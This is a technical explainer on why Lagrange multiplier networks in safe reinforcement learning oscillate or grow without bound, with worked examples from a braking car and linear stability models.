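# Training Lagrange multiplier networks: why they become unstable and how to stabilize them

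## What a multiplier network is and how it is trained

A Lagrange multiplier network is a neural network that helps train a controller to respect safety limits. It is used in safe reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping some measure of danger below a threshold. The network takes in the controller's current situation and outputs one non-negative number, the Lagrange multiplier. The larger the number, the more reward the controller gives up in that situation to reduce the danger. Research groups have trained such networks for simulated robots, driving and real robot arms. During training, the multiplier often swings up and down or keeps growing, and the controller's behaviour becomes erratic too.

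*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car braking before an obstacle. The car's *state* is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Its *action* is how hard it brakes, up to 5 m/s². From speed v, the car needs at least v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. If it is travelling at 20 m/s with 30 metres left, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

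The *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it is also a neural network here. After every time step the car receives a *reward*, which is higher when it brakes more gently, and a *cost*. In this example, a step lasts a tenth of a second, distances are measured to the edge of a safety margin in front of the obstacle, and every step inside the margin has a cost of 1 until the car has stopped. The value v(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from a state s, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor slightly below 1. The cost value v_c(s) is the same sum over costs. Nobody knows these sums exactly during training, so two more networks, the *reward critic* and the *cost critic*, estimate them.

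### One multiplier for an average limit

The standard way to state the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP): find the policy with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected cumulative cost C(π) stays at or below a threshold d. Both expectations run over all the states in which the car might start. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = −J(π) + λ (C(π) − d)

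Training lowers L by changing the policy and raises it by changing the multiplier λ, which may not fall below zero. One can think of λ as an exchange rate. At λ = 2, a unit of expected cost weighs as much as two units of reward. The rule for adjusting it is dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d))

where α is a learning rate. With d = 1 and α = 0.1, a policy whose average cost is 1.5 pushes λ up by 0.05 at each update, and one whose average cost is 0.5 pulls it down by the same amount.

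Learning the multiplier avoids having to guess a penalty weight beforehand, which is hard. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with a fixed penalty on its power use. The robot stood still at a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.001 it ran at about 1.25 m/s, fast enough to reach the end of the course before time was up. No weight they tried gave a moderate speed.

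However, the average cost can meet the limit while some starts exceed it. Suppose half the car's starts are slow and far away, with an expected cost of 0, and the other half are fast and close, with an expected cost of 2. The average equals the limit of 1, so the constraint holds and dual ascent leaves λ unchanged. The fast starts are all still over the limit, but the update doesn't correct this because it depends only on the average.

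Ma and colleagues found this in two experiments. In the first, they trained a policy for the braking car under an average constraint, using only starting states from which stopping was possible. They then tested it from a 100 × 100 grid of speeds and distances. The starts from which it avoided a collision matched the true stopping region poorly. In the second, they trained TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a single multiplier, on a simulated robot that had to press buttons while avoiding obstacles. The limit was 10% dangerous actions, which at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a threshold of d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The trained policy averaged 10.47%, close to the limit, but 52 of 100 test episodes exceeded it. The cost values of individual states were spread roughly symmetrically around 10, so about half of them exceeded the threshold.

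### One multiplier for every state

The remedy is to apply the limit to each state separately, requiring v_c(s) ≤ d for every starting state s from which some policy can achieve it. If every start is one of those states, any policy that meets this limit also meets the average limit, because an average of numbers no larger than d is no larger than d. The reverse is not true, as the two groups of starts show. The stricter rule leaves fewer policies to choose from, so it can only lower the best attainable reward or leave it unchanged. Ma and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction, under convexity assumptions they describe as perhaps "a little strong", but when all starts are feasible, both results can hold only if the best attainable rewards under the two rules are equal. In their obstacle-avoidance tests, the state-wise method earned less reward.

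How strict the rule is depends on what v_c measures. If v_c is a sum of costs over time, a threshold d above zero allows some dangerous moments. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, object to CMDPs for this reason, and add that choosing the threshold takes tuning or prior knowledge of the task. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, uses "state-wise" for the strictest version, which limits the cost of every step. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, enforce such a limit by replacing the sum with the worst violation anywhere along the future path. They also use the example of a car, which must keep a safe distance at all times because a good average distance doesn't help if it collides in one time step. The multiplier works the same way in all these versions.

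When there is a constraint at every state, each state needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single λ applies the same penalty across the whole state space, which usually makes the policy too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot. Speed and distance are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and a table can't hold all the multipliers. A network λ(s) can represent them if nearby states have similar multipliers, an assumption Bohez and colleagues state explicitly. To keep the output from going negative, many implementations, including *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), pass it through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive.

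The Lagrangian becomes

L(π, λ) = E[ −v(s) + λ(s) (v_c(s) − d) ]

with the expectation E taken over starting states. The bracket v_c(s) − d is the violation, g(s) for short. Strictly, the constraint terms ought to be a plain sum over all the states where the limit is achievable, but nobody has a list of those states. Ma and colleagues replace the sum with an average over sampled starts and show that the optimal policy stays the same: multiplying a constraint by the positive probability of its state does not alter whether the constraint holds. It does rescale the multiplier.

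At the optimum, the multiplier λ(s) is zero in states where the cost value is below the limit and can be positive only where the cost value equals the limit. This condition is called *complementary slackness*. It holds because dual ascent changes λ(s) in the direction that increases the Lagrangian L. If the cost value is below the limit, dual ascent lowers λ(s) until it reaches zero. If the cost value is above the limit, dual ascent raises λ(s). So λ(s) stops changing only where g(s) = 0, or where λ(s) is already zero and there is no violation.

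For the car, the multiplier should be zero at 10 m/s with 100 metres left, since the driver can brake later without harm. At 20 m/s with about 40 metres left, it should be positive, because the preference for gentle braking now conflicts with the limit. At 20 m/s with 30 metres left, it has no finite value to settle at. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) interpret the multiplier this way for highway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*: zero means safe, a finite value means the edge of safety, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as unsafe.

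### One pass of the training loop

Training involves four networks. The critics usually score a state together with an action, so Q(s, a) denotes the reward critic's estimate and Q_c(s, a) the cost critic's. In Ma and colleagues' algorithm, feasible actor-critic (FAC), the car first drives under the current policy and stores each step's state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer. The updates then draw random batches from the buffer.

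1. **Reward critic.** For each stored step, the update moves Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, using the action that the current policy would take there.
2. **Cost critic.** The same, with costs. If the step cost 0 and the estimate for the next state is 2, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 1.98.
3. **Policy.** With the critics and the multiplier held fixed, the update shifts the policy towards actions that make −Q(s, a) + λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d) smaller.
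4. **Multiplier network.** With the policy and the critics held fixed, the update changes the multiplier network's weights so as to make λ(s)(Q_c(s, a) − d) larger on average.

To illustrate the policy step, suppose the policy has two possible actions in some state. Soft braking has an estimated reward of −2.0 and an estimated cost of 2, while hard braking has an estimated reward of −2.8 and an estimated cost of 0. With d = 1, the quantity to minimize is 2.0 + λ(s) for soft braking and 2.8 − λ(s) for hard braking. At λ(s) = 0.3 these are 2.3 and 2.5, so the policy prefers soft braking. The preference switches at λ(s) = 0.4, and by 0.5 the values are 2.5 and 2.3, in favor of hard braking. Changing the threshold d shifts both quantities equally, so it affects which action the policy prefers only by changing the multiplier.

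For the multiplier step, write w for the multiplier network's weights. The gradient at a state is the violation times the gradient of the network's own output:

g(s) ∇λ(s), with ∇ taken with respect to w

and the update adds α times the average of this over the batch to w. In the example, soft braking gives g(s) = 2 − 1 = 1, so the step raises λ(s). Hard braking gives −1, and the step lowers it. The size of the violation sets how hard the update pushes, and ∇λ(s) determines which weights move. This is the point at which a network parts company with a scalar. Dual ascent on a scalar adds α times the violation to λ and touches nothing else, whereas here the step goes into weights that every state shares.

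| Network | What its update does | What it takes from the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward critic | Fits the expected future reward | The policy's next action |
| Cost critic | Fits the expected future cost | The policy's next action |
| Policy | Favours actions with high reward and low weighted cost | Both critics' estimates, and λ(s) |
| Multiplier network | Raises λ(s) under violation, lowers it under slack | The cost critic's estimate for the policy's action |

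The multiplier network learns about danger only through the cost critic. The critic's estimate lags behind the policy, which keeps changing in response to the multiplier. An error in the critic, the policy or the multiplier therefore feeds back into itself through the other two.

### Where the method came from

Bohez and colleagues, at DeepMind, first used a network for state-dependent multipliers in large continuous state spaces. Their λ(s) was an extra output of the critic. The robot had to maintain a minimum speed with as little power as possible, so the constraint was a lower bound rather than an upper safety limit. In their comparison, the single scalar multiplier produced larger swings, so a multiplier network is not necessarily less stable. Ma and colleagues applied the idea to state-wise safety in FAC (2021), and named oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier network's updates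 as problems for future work. A follow-up from the same group, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used the same approach and called it "neural multipliers". In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained real robot arms on eight manipulation tasks, with a multiplier network that controls how closely the robot must imitate its human operator in each state. They also report that the multiplier can grow extremely large and destabilize both its own training and the policy's. Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote that stable training of multiplier networks "remains an open challenge" and proposed their own method to address it.

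The instability has three main causes. First, the multiplier overshoots in both directions because its updates rely on the cost critic's estimate of the violation, which lags behind the changing policy. Second, at a state where no policy can meet the limit, the violation stays positive and dual ascent raises the multiplier without bound. Third, all states share the network's weights, so a wrong update at one state changes the multipliers at others.

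## Oscillation between policy, critic and multiplier

A single scalar multiplier also oscillates, so the network can't be the only cause. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports experiments with one multiplier and plain dual ascent on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which touching a hazard incurs a cost. In most environments, the cost overshot the limit or oscillated around it, and took a long time to settle. In one run with a four-legged robot, the oscillations lasted throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with five runs on each of eight tasks, both the scalar multiplier and the multiplier network oscillated strongly.

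### A model with two variables

Two numbers are enough to reproduce this behaviour. Let θ stand for the policy, and let the constraint be θ ≤ 0, so that θ is also the violation. For the braking car, θ could measure how long after the last safe moment the car starts to brake. The loss, which is the negative of the reward, is aθ²/2 − bθ. Here b is the strength with which the reward pulls the policy over the limit, and the curvature a is how quickly that pull weakens as θ grows. Adding the constraint term gives the Lagrangian:

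L(θ, λ) = aθ²/2 − bθ + λθ

The policy descends this function at rate η_θ and the multiplier ascends it at rate η_λ. Writing a prime for the change per update step:

θ' = −η_θ (aθ − b + λ)

λ' = η_λ θ

Both stop changing only at θ = 0 and λ = b, where the policy is exactly at the limit and the multiplier cancels the pull of the reward. Differentiating the equation for θ and replacing λ' with η_λ θ gives

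θ'' + η_θ a θ' + η_θ η_λ θ = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier supplies the spring and the curvature supplies the friction. A solution of the form e^(st) must satisfy

s² + η_θ a s + η_θ η_λ = 0

When η_λ exceeds η_θ a²/4, the values of s are complex numbers and θ oscillates.

With η_θ = 1 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.01. At η_λ = 0.04, s is −0.1 ± 0.173i. The imaginary part gives a period of 2π/0.173, or about 36 steps, and the negative real part makes the oscillations shrink over time. The table shows a run with b = 1 that starts at the limit with no penalty.

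| Step | Violation θ | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.73 (highest) | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0 | 1.16 (highest) |
| 24 | −0.45 | 1.09 |
| 30 | −0.24 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.97 |

The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it rises as long as any violation remains, even a shrinking one. At step 12 it has reached its correct value of 1, but the violation is still 1.49, so the multiplier keeps rising. It peaks at step 18, when the violation has just ended. The excess penalty then makes the policy too cautious, and the multiplier falls only as slack accumulates.

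*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) attributes the oscillation of costs around their budget to this summing. The same overshoot appears without any policy or critic. In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021), gradient descent adjusts text directly until it meets certain constraints. When the text suddenly meets a constraint, that constraint's multiplier is still large and can take several steps to fall to zero. During those steps, it pushes the text further inside the limit than necessary.

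If a = 0, there is no friction and the oscillation never dies out. a is zero when the reward improves at a constant rate as the policy becomes riskier, for example if every extra tenth of a second before braking adds the same reward. At η_λ = 0.04, the swings then repeat about every 31 steps. Because training moves in discrete steps, the order of the updates also matters. If both updates use the old values of θ and λ, each swing is nearly twice as large as the one a cycle earlier. If the multiplier's update uses the new θ, the swings stay the same size.

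For a real policy, which has many parameters, the friction is a matrix. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues define this matrix as the curvature of the loss plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. The system converges if the matrix is positive definite, meaning the combined curvature is upward in every direction. Changing λ therefore changes the friction, unless the constraint is linear, as it is in this example.

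Raising η_λ lowers the peak violation but makes the multiplier overshoot more. At η_λ = 0.01, the violation in the table's run would peak at 3.7 and the multiplier would not overshoot. At 0.08, the violation would peak at 2.2 and the multiplier would overshoot by 31%. Stooke and colleagues found a similar trade-off with the four-legged robot. As they raised the multiplier's learning rate, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. But at high rates the robot also earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. They calculated the violation from the measured cost of recent episodes, so the model without a critic is the one to compare with their results. They addressed the trade-off with PID control, which also reacts to the current violation and its trend.

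### A critic that lags behind the policy

A multiplier network gets its estimate of the constraint violation from the cost critic, which needs time to catch up when the policy changes. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) points out that an ordinary actor-critic algorithm already has two learning speeds to balance and that a learned multiplier adds a third, which makes the problem difficult to optimize in practice.

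To put the critic into the model, let q be its estimate of the violation. At each step q closes a fraction η_c of the gap to the true value, and the multiplier now follows q:

q' = η_c (θ − q)

λ' = η_λ q

The equation for the policy stays the same. A solution of the form e^(st) now has to satisfy

s³ + (η_θ a + η_c) s² + η_θ a η_c s + η_θ η_λ η_c = 0

The swings die out only if every solution s has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh–Hurwitz test says that this is so when the coefficient of s² times the coefficient of s exceeds the constant term. Dividing both sides by η_θ η_c leaves

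a (η_θ a + η_c) > η_λ

Without the critic, the model does not diverge at any multiplier rate if a is positive. With the critic, and with a = 0.2, η_θ = 1 and η_c = 0.1, the highest stable multiplier rate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The table gives the size of each swing relative to the one a full cycle earlier.

| η_λ | Exact violation | Critic with η_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3% | 58% |
| 0.08 | 9% | 139% |

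With a multiplier rate of 0.08, training is stable when the multiplier follows the true violation but diverges when it follows the critic's estimate. The multiplier then keeps rising until the estimate reaches zero, some time after the real violation has ended, and the extra penalty makes the next swing larger. If a = 0, the condition fails at every positive multiplier rate.

Old data causes a similar delay. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on navigation tasks like those in video games. They report significant overshoot when frequent multiplier updates use samples from older policies.

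A real policy relies on the critics to choose its direction, so if it moves too fast, it follows estimates that describe an earlier policy. The condition omits this error because the model applies the critic's delay only to the multiplier. It therefore misleadingly implies that a faster policy always helps, since a larger η_θ adds friction. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) analyses the error for several cooperating agents without constraints. Its bound on the critic's squared error contains the term α²/β, which grows with the policy's step size α and shrinks with the critic's step size β.

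*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the return fell to about zero when the policy's learning rate was raised from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The algorithm used a scalar multiplier, and the task was PointGoal1, in which a simple simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In the working configuration, the critic's learning rate was 10⁻³, which is 200 times the lower policy rate but only about three times the higher one.

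### One learning rate for many states

Now suppose that every state has its own multiplier. To keep the effect of shared weights out of it, imagine that a table stores the multipliers, so an update at one state leaves the others alone. Each state then has its own copy of the model, with its own curvature and its own critic delay. It also has its own sensitivity k, which is how much the expected cost changes when the policy changes by one unit. The constraint becomes kθ ≤ 0, and the stability condition becomes

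a (η_θ a + η_c) > k² η_λ

The multiplier's effective learning rate at a state is k² η_λ, so it is nine times as high where the cost is three times as sensitive to the policy.

For the car, the cost's sensitivity to braking varies greatly with speed and distance. At 20 m/s with 41 metres left, braking steadily at 4.9 m/s² stops the car just in time, while braking at 4.8 m/s² takes it into the safety margin. At 10 m/s with 100 metres left, 0.5 m/s² is enough, so braking at 4.8 or 4.9 m/s² gives the same cost.

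The highest stable multiplier rate also depends on curvature and critic speed. The next table gives this rate for four kinds of state, with η_θ = 1 and k = 1.

| Kind of state | a | η_c | Highest stable η_λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved reward, fast critic | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Curved reward, slow critic | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.042 |
| Nearly flat reward, fast critic | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0024 |
| Nearly flat reward, slow critic | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

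The stability limits on the rate differ by a factor of 100. A shared rate of 0.01 is stable where the reward is curved but diverges where it is nearly flat. A shared rate of 0.0005 is stable everywhere but very slow in states that could tolerate a higher one. With a curved reward and a fast critic, the error in the multiplier halves about every 20 steps at 0.01 and about every 270 steps at 0.0005. Meanwhile, the car keeps violating the constraint or braking too hard in states where the problem was easy to correct.

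How often a state comes up in training also affects how long each cycle takes. If a state makes up one in a thousand of the samples, its policy, critic and multiplier all learn a thousand times more slowly. The three rates shrink by the same factor, so the stability condition stays the same, but a cycle that took 36 steps now takes 36,000. By then the policy in other states may have changed completely, which would change the future cost of passing through this one.

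The multiplier can also change how often the policy visits a state s. If λ(s) overshoots, the policy may learn to avoid s. New data from s then becomes rare, so λ(s) receives few corrective updates and stays too high.

### A critic whose target moves with the multiplier

The algorithm described so far trains separate critics for reward and cost, but a simpler design uses only one. Roy and colleagues note that any ordinary reinforcement learning method can optimize the policy for a given λ if it treats reward minus λ times cost as the reward. A single *mixed critic* can then estimate the future sum of this combined quantity. However, the critic's target changes whenever λ changes, even if the policy and the environment stay the same.

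In the braking example from the previous section, soft braking had an expected reward of −2.0 and an expected cost of 2, while hard braking had −2.8 and 0. At λ = 0.3, soft braking is better because its correct mixed value is −2.6, compared with −2.8 for hard braking. If λ rises to 0.5, the value of soft braking should fall to −3.0, which makes hard braking better. But a mixed critic that closes a tenth of the gap to the correct value at each update needs seven updates before its estimate for soft braking drops below −2.8. Until then, the policy keeps choosing soft braking, the violation continues, and the multiplier rises further than it needed to.

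Separate critics avoid this delay. Their estimates of −2.0 and 2 remain correct when λ changes, and the policy update combines them using the current λ, so the preference switches as soon as λ passes 0.4.

*Why Dedicated Critics*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses the two designs for problems with several constraints. It proves that multiplier drift biases a mixed critic but not dedicated critics, one for the reward and one for each constraint. The experiments used a toy problem and a realistic simulation of power-system control with multiple operating limits. In the power system, the design with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints, but the mixed design did not. The proof concerns drift from the multipliers. A dedicated cost critic still has to follow the policy, so the delay η_c in the model remains.

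*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) used separate critics to coordinate neighbourhood batteries on simulated electricity networks. Its four critics, for operating cost, the size of voltage violations, the number of voltage violations, and line overload, were combined only in the policy update. The method reduced the main measure of voltage violation by up to 80.5% compared with other methods. Part of that reduction may come from its new way of representing the electricity network to the policy, rather than from the separate critics.

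Separate critics are now the usual choice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Stooke and colleagues adopted them in 2020 because λ may change rapidly. Some theoretical work still uses mixed critics, such as *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), whose constrained algorithm updates its components at three different speeds. A mixed critic can track the multiplier if the multiplier changes slowly enough.

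A multiplier network also needs separate critics because a mixed critic would compute the wrong penalty. The state-wise Lagrangian multiplies the whole future cost from state s by λ(s), while a mixed critic would multiply each future cost by the multiplier of the state where it occurs. The two penalties are equal when the multiplier is a scalar, but they can differ when it varies by state. Suppose λ is 0.5 at the current state and 0 at the next, and the only cost is 2, at the next state. Ignoring discounting, the state-wise penalty is 1 and the mixed critic's penalty is 0.

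### Where the linear model stops being a guide

The thresholds in this section, such as 0.01 and 0.06, can't be copied directly into a training script, because most implementations use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate in the script is not the η of the model. Some implementations also change the form of the update. For example, one configuration in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* adjusts the logarithm of λ, so the same step changes a large multiplier more than a small one. The direction of most effects still carries over. Less curvature, a slower critic and a more sensitive cost all lower the highest multiplier learning rate at which a run stays stable.

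The model also describes only small movements around the solution, where λ is positive. In the diverging example, each swing takes λ lower until it reaches zero, its minimum. The policy then drifts back over the limit, and λ starts to climb again. Because this minimum keeps the swings from growing indefinitely, a run that oscillates at a constant size may still have unstable learning rates.

When the curvature is negative, it amplifies the oscillation instead of damping it. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example: minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 with a multiplier of about 0.58. The curvature of the Lagrangian there is −cos x − λ sin x, or about −1.15. Plain gradient descent and ascent doesn't converge on this problem, but a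 suitably damped multiplier update does. A policy network's loss is also non-convex, so its curvature may change sign during training.

The equations also leave out noise. Ramirez and colleagues note that when the violation is estimated from small random batches, the multiplier keeps fluctuating instead of settling. If the friction is weak, every random error starts a new swing before the last one has faded. The run can then look unstable even at learning rates that satisfy the condition.

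The model assumes that the critic's estimate lags behind the true cost but always moves towards it. Its most serious omission is that a real critic's estimate can also move away from the true cost. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low estimated cost, which tend to include those whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic's training targets then use these underestimates, and the error grows. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the estimate of a cost critic without a lower limit reached about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. Preventing the estimate from going below zero fixed this particular failure.

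A critic can also be wrong without diverging. Suppose it estimates a cost of 0 for both soft and hard braking, when soft braking actually costs 2 and the threshold is 1. The penalty is then the same for both actions at every λ, so the car always brakes softly. If the critic's estimate is also used to update the multiplier, the estimated violation is −1 and λ falls to zero. For this kind of reason, *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) uses a separate cost estimate to update the multiplier.

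But measuring the cost correctly is not enough if the policy still depends on the faulty critic. The measured violation is +1 at every update, so λ rises without limit while the car keeps braking softly. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which the multiplier likewise diverges and the policy stays unsafe, because the learned cost gives the policy no direction for reducing it.

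## States where the constraint cannot be met

At some states, the multiplier has no correct value to settle at, unlike in the model of the previous section. Ma and colleagues call a state infeasible if its cost value exceeds the limit d under every policy. The braking car is in such a state at 20 m/s with 30 metres left. Under full braking, it enters the safety margin after 2 seconds and needs 2 more seconds to stop, so it spends 20 steps inside the margin, starting 20 steps from now. The discounted cost is about 15, and softer braking makes it higher. With d = 1, the violation g(s) is therefore at least about 14 under any policy.

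### Growth without limit

Ma and colleagues state as a corollary that, under dual ascent, λ(s) goes to infinity at every infeasible state. They prove this by noting that the factor g(s) in the multiplier's gradient is always positive there, so every update increases λ(s). They tacitly assume that the violation doesn't shrink towards zero and that only updates at s change λ(s). The car satisfies the first assumption. A table of multipliers would satisfy the second, but a network satisfies it only roughly, because updates at other states also change its output at s.

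λ(s) grows linearly, without oscillating, because the violation never changes sign. Suppose the violation is 0.5, which at 20 m/s means the car is a little over 10 centimetres short of the 40 metres it needs. With an effective step of 0.01, each update raises λ(s) by 0.01 times the violation, or 0.005, so after 100,000 updates λ(s) is 500.

The policy's gradient at this state is the reward gradient plus λ(s) times the cost gradient. If the two gradients have equal norms, reward supplies 1/501 of the total weight, or about 0.2%, at λ(s) = 500, compared with a third at λ(s) = 2. Yu and colleagues point out that when the multiplier is this large, reward drops out of the objective at infeasible states and the policy simply minimizes the violation. That is the right behaviour for a car that can't stop in time, but a multiplier of 20 would have been enough to produce it, and the further growth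 to 500 does damage elsewhere.

A large multiplier at one state harms the others because all states share the policy network. Suppose that in a batch of 256 states, the size Ma and colleagues used, one state has λ(s) = 500 and the others have λ(s) = 0. If every reward and cost gradient has norm 1, the gradient at the infeasible state can have a norm of up to 501. The gradients of the other 255 states add up to a norm of at most 255, and only if they all point in the same direction. An optimizer such as Adam then shrinks the whole step to compensate, which leaves the other states with very little influence. Bohez and colleagues also warn that training a policy network is especially sensitive to large swings in the values it optimizes. The multiplier network also shares weights across states, so a growing multiplier at one state raises the multipliers of nearby states.

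Keeping infeasible states out of the training data is hard. Yu and colleagues note that starting states are usually drawn uniformly from the states that are currently safe, and some of those lead to a violation whatever the policy does. Nobody knows the boundary between feasible and infeasible states in advance. Even if every starting state is feasible, the policy will make mistakes during training. A car that starts at 20 m/s with 60 metres left and coasts for 1.5 seconds reaches the infeasible state above, and the replay buffer stores it with the other states.

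Ma and colleagues used this growth as a warning signal. At a feasible state on the edge of the limit, the optimal multiplier balances the reward gradient against the cost gradient, so it should be close to the ratio of their norms. They used the average ratio, which was 2 in their Safety Gym tasks, as the threshold for treating a multiplier as infinite. In one test episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks stood in the robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier dropped after the blocks moved, and it was zero on the final stretch to the goal.

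### A limit of zero

The multiplier can also get stuck at a high value in a safe state if the cost is never negative, as with a count of dangerous steps, and the threshold d is zero. The violation g(s) then equals v_c(s), which is never negative, so an update at s can raise λ(s) or leave it unchanged but never lower it.

Suppose the car is in a feasible state, travelling at 20 m/s with 60 metres left. Early in training, the policy brakes too late and the cost is 10. With an effective step of 0.01, λ(s) rises by 0.1 per update and reaches 100 after 1,000 updates. The policy then learns to stop in time, the cost falls to zero, and λ(s) stays at 100 for the rest of training.

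With an exact critic this would be harmless. Actions with zero cost carry zero penalty at any λ, so the policy could still choose the most rewarding of them. But a learned critic might assign a safe action a cost of 0.02. At λ(s) = 100, that error adds a penalty of 2, which exceeds the 0.8 difference in reward between soft and hard braking in the earlier example. The policy then avoids safe actions whose cost the critic overestimates, even when they are better for the task.

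Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran FAC, which has a multiplier network, and PPO-Lagrangian, which has a single scalar multiplier, with a threshold of zero. On two Safety Gym tasks, FAC's average multiplier grew quickly, to as much as nine times the scalar multiplier of their own method, and FAC's reward and cost were both very low. The effect is not limited to networks, since PPO-Lagrangian had few violations but earned almost no reward, which they attribute to its multiplier growing too large too soon.

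The results varied by task, and FAC still earned a decent reward with few violations on a drone task. The results also don't isolate the effect. Ganai and colleagues point out that in a random environment, even the best policy has some chance of a violation from a large share of states. With a threshold of zero, all those states are infeasible, and their multipliers would grow anyway.

The obvious remedy is a small tolerance d, which lets the multiplier fall in states with zero cost. With d = 0.1, the violation in such a state is −0.1, so at an effective step of 0.01 each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.001. The multiplier of 100 that built up in 1,000 updates then takes 100,000 to disappear. A larger tolerance lowers it faster but permits more danger. With a cost of 1 per dangerous step and a discount factor of 0.99, a cost value of 0.1 allows a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous step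 right now, or a certain dangerous step about 230 steps ahead, because discounting shrinks its cost to 0.1.

The tolerance also has to be larger than the critic's error. If the critic overestimates the cost of a safe state by 0.2, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves an apparent violation of 0.1, and the multiplier keeps rising.

Changing the update rule doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues also require a feasibility measure g(s) to be at most zero, and their standard example is a discounted count of dangerous steps. The dual target in their augmented Lagrangian method is the larger of zero and λ(s) + ρg(s), so if g(s) is never negative, the target is never below the current multiplier.

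Another option is to measure safety on a scale that goes below zero. Yu and colleagues do this by limiting the worst value of a signed quantity, such as how far the car intrudes into its margin. A car that always stays at least 5 metres clear then has a violation of −5, and its multiplier falls quickly without any tolerance. This requires a measured distance instead of a simple danger signal. Ganai and colleagues add that the worst value is a weak guide for training, because it doesn't change when the policy removes all the smaller violations along the same path. Outside the feasible set, a policy that minimizes only the worst violation can therefore keep violating the constraint indefinitely, even when it could return to safety.

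### Three causes of a rising multiplier

A state's multiplier can keep rising because the state is infeasible, because the policy hasn't yet learned to meet the constraint there, or because the critic overestimates the cost. The multiplier network receives the same signal in all three cases, an estimated cost above d, so a rising multiplier doesn't prove that the state is infeasible.

| Cause | True cost under the current policy | Lowest cost any policy can achieve | What λ(s) should do |
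|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible state | Above d | Above d | Stop at a value high enough for the safest action |
| Policy still learning | Above d | At or below d | Rise until the policy improves, then fall |
| Critic overestimates | At or below d | At or below d | Fall, or stay at zero |

At 20 m/s with 41 metres left, the car can stop, but an untrained policy brakes too late. Here the rise in λ(s) is useful because it trains the policy to brake in time. But the policy may take so long to learn this that λ(s) reaches a value that takes even longer to bring back down.

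An overestimate is more serious when the threshold d is low. Suppose the true cost is 0.8, the critic's estimate is 0.5 too high, and d = 1. The apparent violation is 0.3, so λ(s) rises. If the policy can reduce the true cost to 0.5, the estimate falls to 1 and λ(s) stops rising, though the policy is then more cautious than necessary. But if d = 0.1, even a policy with a true cost of zero appears to violate the limit by 0.4, and the multiplier behaves as it would at an infeasible state.

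Ma and colleagues argue that the cost value alone isn't enough to distinguish an infeasible state from one that a better policy could make safe, and that using it this way would require more accurate estimates than reinforcement learning usually provides. They propose using the size of the multiplier instead. Their evidence from the robot tasks is one episode from each of two tasks, and the multiplier's size can be misleading during training. For example, with an effective step of 0.01, a feasible state with a violation of 5 during the first 10,000 updates reaches λ(s) = 500, while an infeasible state with a violation of 0.1 reaches only 100 after 100,000 updates. A threshold between these values would misclassify both states until the first multiplier had come down.

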